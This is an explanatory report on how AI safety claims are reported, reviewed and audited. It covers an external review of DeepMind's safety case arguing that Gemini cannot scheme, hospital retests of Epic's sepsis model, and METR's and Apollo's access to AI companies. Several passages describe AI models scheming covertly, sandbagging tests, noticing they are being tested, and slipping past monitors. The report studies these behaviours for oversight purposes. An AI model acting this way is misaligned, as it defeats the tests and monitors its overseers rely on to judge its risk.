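In the Gemini report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This comparison showed steady improvement, but not how the model performed relative to human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

All three researchers who produced these scores had helped write STREAM, so they had a stake in the standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people score most tests separately and invited the companies to object. The companies were among the most open in the industry, so their results are probably better than the 2025 industry average. They had also published their reports before STREAM existed, so we can infer little from the scores about reports in late 2026.

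Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on the features in their template. A score of 0 meant no information, 1 minimal and 2 comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the testers evaluated (1.25), and lowest for how developers chose and paid the testers (0.15). Twelve of the 20 reports stated assumptions, seven described the auditors' access or resources, and none stated when its findings would expire. Google DeepMind's four documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice varied a lot even within one company.

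Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their form for three models from public documents. They found no safety tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, and for Gemini Flash 2.0 they found a mention of an internal safety review but none of its findings. Three models are too few to show how common such gaps are.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, collected public test results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%.

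A blank in this database doesn't prove that the developer never published the setting, because the software that collected the results may have missed it in a long document, though a reader would have to search for it too. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers can rarely compare two sources. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise.

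### Signs of a misleading report

**Selective reporting** means publishing the tests that went well and leaving out the others. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Readers can look for a mismatch between the tests that a company ran, or said it would run, and those it reports. A test in one report may be missing from the next, or appear in an unusual format without explanation.

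Developers can also report selectively within a single test. STREAM gives an invented example in which a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% when it has extra software support and more time and only the best of five attempts counts. A developer who published only the lower score would make a potentially dangerous model look less capable. Reporting results under several conditions and registering the test plan with an outsider in advance both make this harder.

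**Averages can hide failures** even when nobody intends to mislead. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, summarised its safety in one score, 80.6, the average across six datasets. Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell from this how the model did on particular risks such as toxicity or bias. A model that scored 95 on five of the datasets and 8.6 on the sixth would have the same average. The sign of this problem is a single figure without a breakdown or a worst case. In the crosswalk entry, an overall failure rate of 0.1% hid a 20% rate for pedestrians who sped up.

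**Boilerplate limitations** are warnings that would be as true of any other system, such as "simulation may not reflect all real-world conditions". If a warning would fit unchanged in a competitor's report, it probably gives no information about this test. Another sign of boilerplate is that none of the limitations affects a reported number or restricts how anyone may use the system.

Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they studied mentioned limitations, usually in general terms. OpenAI discussed only what it had not tested, such as classified information, and not weaknesses in its procedures. The report on Cohere's Aya model discussed specific problems with its prompts, its coverage of languages and the reproducibility of its results. The crosswalk company could replace the boilerplate sentence with "We have no data on how people on Route A walk, so our collision rate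 could be far too low."

### What a company may withhold

Some details should stay private. A report on biological risks shouldn't name the pathogen in a test question or explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers may also keep most test questions secret, because a future model could learn the answers from published ones. The crosswalk company has good reason to withhold its source code and video of identifiable pedestrians, but not the number of failures, the assumptions or the test conditions.

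Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still get full credit, as follows:

1. Leave out only the sensitive part. A sample question can have the pathogen blacked out and still show how difficult the task is.
2. Give the missing details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute.
3. State in the report what this third party received.
4. Print the third party's own statement about it in the report.

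Readers then have to trust the third party instead of the developer, so the value of the remedy depends on what the statement covers. "We reviewed the company's methods and found them appropriate" is nearly worthless. A useful statement for the crosswalk might be: "We reran 500 of the 10,000 crossings on the company's software and got the same result each time. We did not check the pedestrian model." It should also disclose who paid for the work. (Whether the third party is free to publish criticism is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

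### What the law requires

All three standards are voluntary. The rules in the table below require some disclosure, but much of it goes to regulators rather than the public.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Technical documentation, including testing and results, to regulators on request |
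| EU Code of Practice for these models | In force, but voluntary | Risk assessments and test results to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce a serious risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy in testing and known risks, to organisations that use the system |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
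| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A public safety plan; serious incidents to the state |
| US rules for medical devices similar to one already on sale | In force | A brief public summary of the tests, or a promise to send safety information to anyone who asks |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | In force since 2021 | Certain crashes, to the road-safety regulator |

The high-risk duties come closest to the seven items, but lawmakers have postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its maker later changes the design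 significantly.

According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the same amendment lets the AI Office inspect some providers, compel them to hand over information, and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. These powers help the regulator check a provider's claims, but outsiders still can't check them.

SB 53 goes further towards public disclosure, though only for large developers of the most powerful models and only for catastrophic risks. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. This resembles STREAM's remedy, except that no independent party has to read the redacted material. The summaries the law requires could also leave out the detail needed to rerun a test.

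The crosswalk car falls largely outside these rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the AI Act reaches motor vehicles mainly through separate vehicle laws. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to give their safety documentation to the approval authority but don't require them to publish it. The American order covers crashes on the road, not failures in a simulator. The company could therefore legally withhold its ten failed crossings, unless the city makes the full entry a condition of the permit.

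## Review the claim from outside

The crosswalk company's full entry lists four collisions, so any careful reader can see that its claim fails. Most safety claims don't fail so visibly, and an external reviewer has to look for the weak step. The reviewer can examine the developer's argument or test the system again on new data. Retesting can show that a published number doesn't hold elsewhere, even if nobody outside the company has seen how the system works.

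### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. An argument from inability would hold even if the model had bad aims, so DeepMind didn't have to show that its aims were good. The argument has two branches:

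- **What scheming requires.** To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its setting and can use them.
- **What the model can do.** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is its poor performance on five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness.

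If severe harm requires both abilities, lacking one of them is enough to rule it out.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. The team had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

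Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that members wouldn't influence one another. Together, these notes already contained many of the final findings, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. A developer who can't wait three months could probably learn a lot from a few experienced readers in a week or two.

### Fix the scope

A reviewer first checks that the case states its decision, harm, system, setting and end date, as any testable claim should. The reviewer should ask for anything missing before continuing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that a team in close contact with DeepMind could have rejected the case at this stage and requested the missing material.

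DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had written that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers replied that a developer still has to say what scale of harm its case covers. To continue the review, they set their own threshold, based on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

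They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant only within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text covered only harm through scheming. Anyone who read only the headline would think the claim also applied to a misaligned model that did damage openly.

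DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the models that followed it within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, its engineers would be working to improve some of the abilities that must stay weak for the case to hold, because a model that plans well and understands its setting is more useful to customers. The time limit is also a problem for reviewers, because a three-month review that starts when the developer publishes a four-month case leaves one month to act on the findings.

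### Obtain or build a model of the system

The reviewer next needs a description of the system's parts and how they affect one another. If the developer has one, the reviewer should ask for it, since the developer presumably relied on it when writing the case.

DeepMind published none, so the reviewers built one with eleven parts. Two are human roles, the person who sets the task and the person who approves the work. Others run the model as an agent, store its memory, connect it to tools, limit its permissions, monitor it, keep logs and respond to incidents. The language model is another part, and the reviewers concluded that DeepMind's tests had mainly examined it. An agent with a memory and access to internal documents may have much more information about its setting than the same model in a short test.

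The reviewers had to guess from public information how Google uses Gemini. Some of their objections would no longer apply if Google's actual arrangements were different, but DeepMind would have to describe those arrangements to show this.

### List the routes to harm and judge the stakes

Reviewers should list the ways the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, because a ready-made list tends to limit what people think of. They can then compare the two and ask the developer about each difference.

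DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, research, and decisions. The reviewers added several that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might give an agent far more access than its task needs, or a company might hand over so much work to AI that its staff no longer understand the results well enough to notice a fault. These threats don't refute a claim about scheming, but a company deciding whether to deploy the model needs to consider them.

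The team didn't fully follow its own advice. All six had read DeepMind's paper, including its three threats, before they brainstormed. A larger team could give some members only a description of the system until they had finished their list.

The list helps the reviewer judge how much rigour is needed, given the stakes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used three questions from the car industry: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone could stop it in time. They rated severity at the top of the scale, because the case is about severe harm. They rated exposure as high if the model worked on products with billions of users, and still substantial if only DeepMind used it. They rated control as uncertain, because scheming is by definition hard to notice.

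In aviation or car manufacturing, that combination would require a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind published no such rating, so readers couldn't tell what standard of evidence it had set for itself.

### Check the logic

Next, two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. They recorded 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already disclosed. But disclosing a defeater doesn't resolve it. DeepMind said its case would hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk from the open defeaters or explain why that risk was acceptable.

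One of the new defeaters concerns how the two branches fit together. The case requires Gemini to lack only one of the abilities, which is enough only if severe harm always requires both. A model that can't work out its own situation might still cause harm if someone tells it what it needs to know. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities. The argument would then still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of them.

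The case also depends on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled. The reviewers found no data or case studies behind this premise, and they looked for counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
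- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Neither disaster involved stealth. In both, people had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed.

Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim concerns deliberate sabotage. Still, CrowdStrike is good evidence that ordinary oversight doesn't always prevent severe harm, and an analogy that assumes it does needs more support. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. That case is closer to scheming because the trader meant to deceive, although DeepMind could reply that this trader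 was unusually good at deception.

None of the examples shows that oversight at Google is weak. DeepMind could answer them by describing its controls and giving evidence that they work.

### Weigh the evidence

The reviewers ask how surprising the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were false, and divide this into three questions. Do the tests measure the right ability? Did the system really do badly on them? Would it also lack the ability in real use? They rated the support on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

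| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The safety case needs the claim in the bottom row, where the evidence is weakest.

The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests had the same design, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a test 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 45% of the time because the test is hard. Each failure favours the conclusion that the model lacks awareness by two to one. Eleven independent failures would favour it by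 about 2,000 to one, but three would favour it by only eight to one.

A model can also fail a test despite understanding its situation, because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. It may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. It also acknowledged that its human comparison scores came from very few people.

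Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. A third, a long strategy task, was hard to interpret because a model that plans badly would fail it no matter how stealthy it was. In a test of influence, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The team chose not to publish numerical scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who weighed the evidence found that rating it made them examine it from different angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. A reviewer with little time could skip the scale and consider how a dangerous model would probably have scored on each test.

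### Write a counter-case

A counter-case against a safety argument has an easier task than the argument itself. It doesn't have to show that harm will happen, only that the argument fails to justify its conclusion. The reviewer chooses a step that much of the argument depends on and sets out, with evidence, why that step doesn't hold. The developer can answer a counter-case point by point, which is harder to do with a loose list of complaints. The reviewers wrote three:

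**The tests can't support the claim.** Besides the problems with sandbagging and repetitive tests, the reviewers say that no known method can establish a failure probability as low as aviation's 10⁻⁹ by black-box testing alone. By the rule of three, that would take three billion realistic, independent trials without a failure. The reviewers don't show that 10⁻⁹ is the right target for Gemini, but even a target of one in 100,000 would need 300,000 such trials, far more than sixteen small sets of tasks could provide. Tests of stealth also become less informative as models improve, since a sufficiently stealthy model would pass as harmless.

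**Oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumes.** The case leaves out who reviews the model's work, who can stop the model and how quickly. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can read. Companies also have a commercial reason to check less as they come to trust a system.

Good test scores don't show that a company controls changes made after the test, keeps up oversight when it becomes expensive, or employs competent testers. Aviation and medical-device regulators therefore look at the organisation as well as the product.

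The objection about testing only the product would apply to almost any AI developer's published safety case, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field. The finding that nine of eleven tests shared one design is more useful to DeepMind, because its researchers could fix that by writing different tests. A reviewer of the crosswalk company should be as specific. If the video supported it, "Your simulated pedestrians never speed up after the car starts to brake, and people on Route A do" would be a much stronger counter-case than "Simulators are unreliable."

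### What the reviewers could and could not check

DeepMind made the review possible by publishing its argument as a diagram, describing and releasing its tests, and listing many of its own doubts. Without the diagram, nobody could have noticed that the headline claim was broader than the text. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of the company's critical capability levels, including the one for deceptive alignment. A reviewer with only that sentence could agree or disagree with it but couldn't find a faulty step in the argument behind it.

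The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had a hazard log, numerical risk targets or an estimate of the remaining risk, because it had published none of these. They also couldn't see how oversight works inside Google or find out whether the model had underperformed on purpose. Their procedure didn't include rerunning the tests, so they took DeepMind's scores as given and judged what they implied.

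The reviewers may also have applied the wrong standard. They judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, though they say they couldn't tell whether it had. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public summary, cites the safety case. But the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, describes its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

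If the case was exploratory research, it's unfair to fault it for lacking a hazard log or a list of events that would invalidate it. The criticism of the evidence holds either way, because a research paper also shouldn't treat eleven similar tests as eleven separate pieces of evidence. The complaints that DeepMind broke the rules of claims-argument-evidence notation matter least. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and a team trained in another method would probably have put less weight on notation.

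Parts of the case are now out of date. Version 3.1 of the framework, from 17 April 2026, lists a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Google's safety report on a newer model and found that the model was much more aware of being tested. Test scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about current Gemini models.

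In their later work on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues write that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. They also argue that DeepMind's case never rested on inability alone, because it relied on oversight inside Google. A company that buys access to the model doesn't get that oversight.

### Retest on new data

A retest is narrower than a review of the argument. It checks whether the system performs as its developer reported when someone else measures it on different cases. The best-known example in medical AI involves the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's software,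 and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

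| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients for whom a warning matters most. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

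The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic and his team defined sepsis differently. Epic hadn't miscalculated, but it had identified cases from hospital bills, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

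A reader of Epic's argument might have questioned its definition of sepsis, but couldn't have known how much the definition mattered until the retest measured the effect.

Epic objected to the alert threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. There would be fewer than 6,128 false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already misses. The AUROC would not change, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

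Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with the original model running silently on the same patients:

| | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
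| AUROC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better everywhere, and its AUROC was in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff who want to catch sepsis within the next four hours would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts for each case. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

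Even these figures may overstate how well the scores work. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores then. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The new alerts were also live during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the switch.

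In August 2025, four years after the Michigan retest, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

Sepsis is a good subject for retesting because it is common and hospitals record who develops it. Nobody has a comparable record of severe harm from scheming models, so outsiders can repeat DeepMind's tests but can't check its conclusion against outcomes. The argument for such a claim needs closer review because there is less other evidence to judge it by.

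The crosswalk case falls in between. A collision rate of one in two million is too low to retest in a six-month trial, but a university team could film a few thousand people crossing Route A and compare how they walk with the company's disturbance model. Simulating new crossings based on the film would test the company's pedestrian model, the weakest assumption in its table, whereas rerunning its 10,000 simulated crossings would check only that it had counted correctly.

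## Give reviewers access and the right to publish

The crosswalk company published its four collisions, but it could have hidden worse results without any reader noticing. Its entry mentions one earlier batch of crossings, with 31 failures. If the company had run five earlier batches and mentioned only one, the entry would look the same. To check for missing batches, someone has to count the batches on the company's servers. The company can't open those servers to everyone, because they also hold its source code and video of identifiable pedestrians.

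AI developers' reports have the same weakness. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and 47 colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. Reporting standards and disclosure laws can narrow that gap, but Brundage and colleagues think many details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can use. Some of the 48 work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal.

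### Four levels of assurance

An audit can't be more reliable than the information the auditor takes on trust. If there is a one in 100 chance that the crosswalk company left failed runs out of its logs, an auditor who only reanalyses those logs can't reduce the doubt about the collision count below one in 100. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor saw and how much they had to assume.

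| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the conclusion depends on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Heavily | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Less | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
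| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with continuous checks at the top level | Very little; at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit of the crosswalk company could establish that version 4.3 of the software had four collisions in the runs the company handed over. To establish that the company had handed over every run, the auditor would need access to the servers and permission to question the staff who operate them.

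Auditing the whole company rather than one system matters because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. For a company-wide audit, Brundage and colleagues list access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

### Access creates security risks

Anyone who steals a reviewer's password gets the reviewer's access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access over security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need. The report, published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies.

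The report identifies seven security risks. An attacker might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident or steal a reviewer's login, and access might continue after the review ends. The report rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, which range from querying the model to working with its internals, its training data or the computers that run it. It then matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

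With such a table, a company and its reviewer can negotiate particular permissions instead of "access" in general. A university team that wants to compare the crosswalk company's simulated pedestrians with video of real ones needs the disturbance model but not the driving software. If the team later wants to rerun the braking tests, it could use a company computer, with a login that expires after a week.

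The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues concede that their lists are incomplete. Google supported the project, and a developer has reason to emphasise the dangers of access. But the danger is real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

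### What METR learned from the unpublished version

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low for its models. This conclusion rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could limit the harm. The public version left out some material.

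Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read the internal version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

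A reader who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic will misunderstand this result, because the conclusion depends mostly on the models' weakness. Developers try to make each new model stronger. With a more capable model, the same safeguards could leave a much higher risk, and Anthropic might not notice.

Jurkovic and colleagues also report in the review that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no outsider could have worked out. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a redaction that protects security can also make a company look better, and readers can't tell when this has happened unless someone who has seen both versions is free to tell them.

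Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's own document, so the review provides a very low level of assurance. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. That speaks well of Anthropic, but readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes.

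### When the key evidence stays secret

METR had much more access for its next review. From mid-August to late October, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help was probably the main reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

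This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it did. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

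Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they still have to take METR's judgement on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on such judgement. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards if reviewers publish their opinions but the evidence stays hidden.

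Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditors with financial auditors, who also publish conclusions about records the public never sees. The comparison is weaker than it looks because financial auditors apply accounting rules that thousands of other people know. Two competent AI reviewers could read the same internal documents and disagree, and METR's team had some disagreements about the speed-up. Until AI reviewers have shared standards, they should publish as much of the underlying evidence as security allows.

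### The White House accord and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September the White House released an Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories.

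Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap would allow the crosswalk company to hire the consultants who designed its collision checker as its assessors.

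Companies and reviewers then had to negotiate the terms themselves. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. The two sides got stuck on information that companies regard as valuable intellectual property but reviewers need to judge a model's risks. For example, a training method might be both a competitive advantage and the reason a model learned to deceive.

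Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

As recently as June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published post. Both companies' new terms improve on that, but they differ greatly from each other. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has published the clearest account of OpenAI's new terms.

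| | METR at Anthropic (15 October) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
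| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved employees; Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disagreement | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

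OpenAI's terms include another restriction, which it calls attestation. If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that shows the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

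OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other assessors. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

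Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says employees "tell you what you're missing". According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

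OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair points about a pilot. But a list of approved employees is a poor way to find problems the company doesn't know about, because the company chooses the names based on what it already knows.

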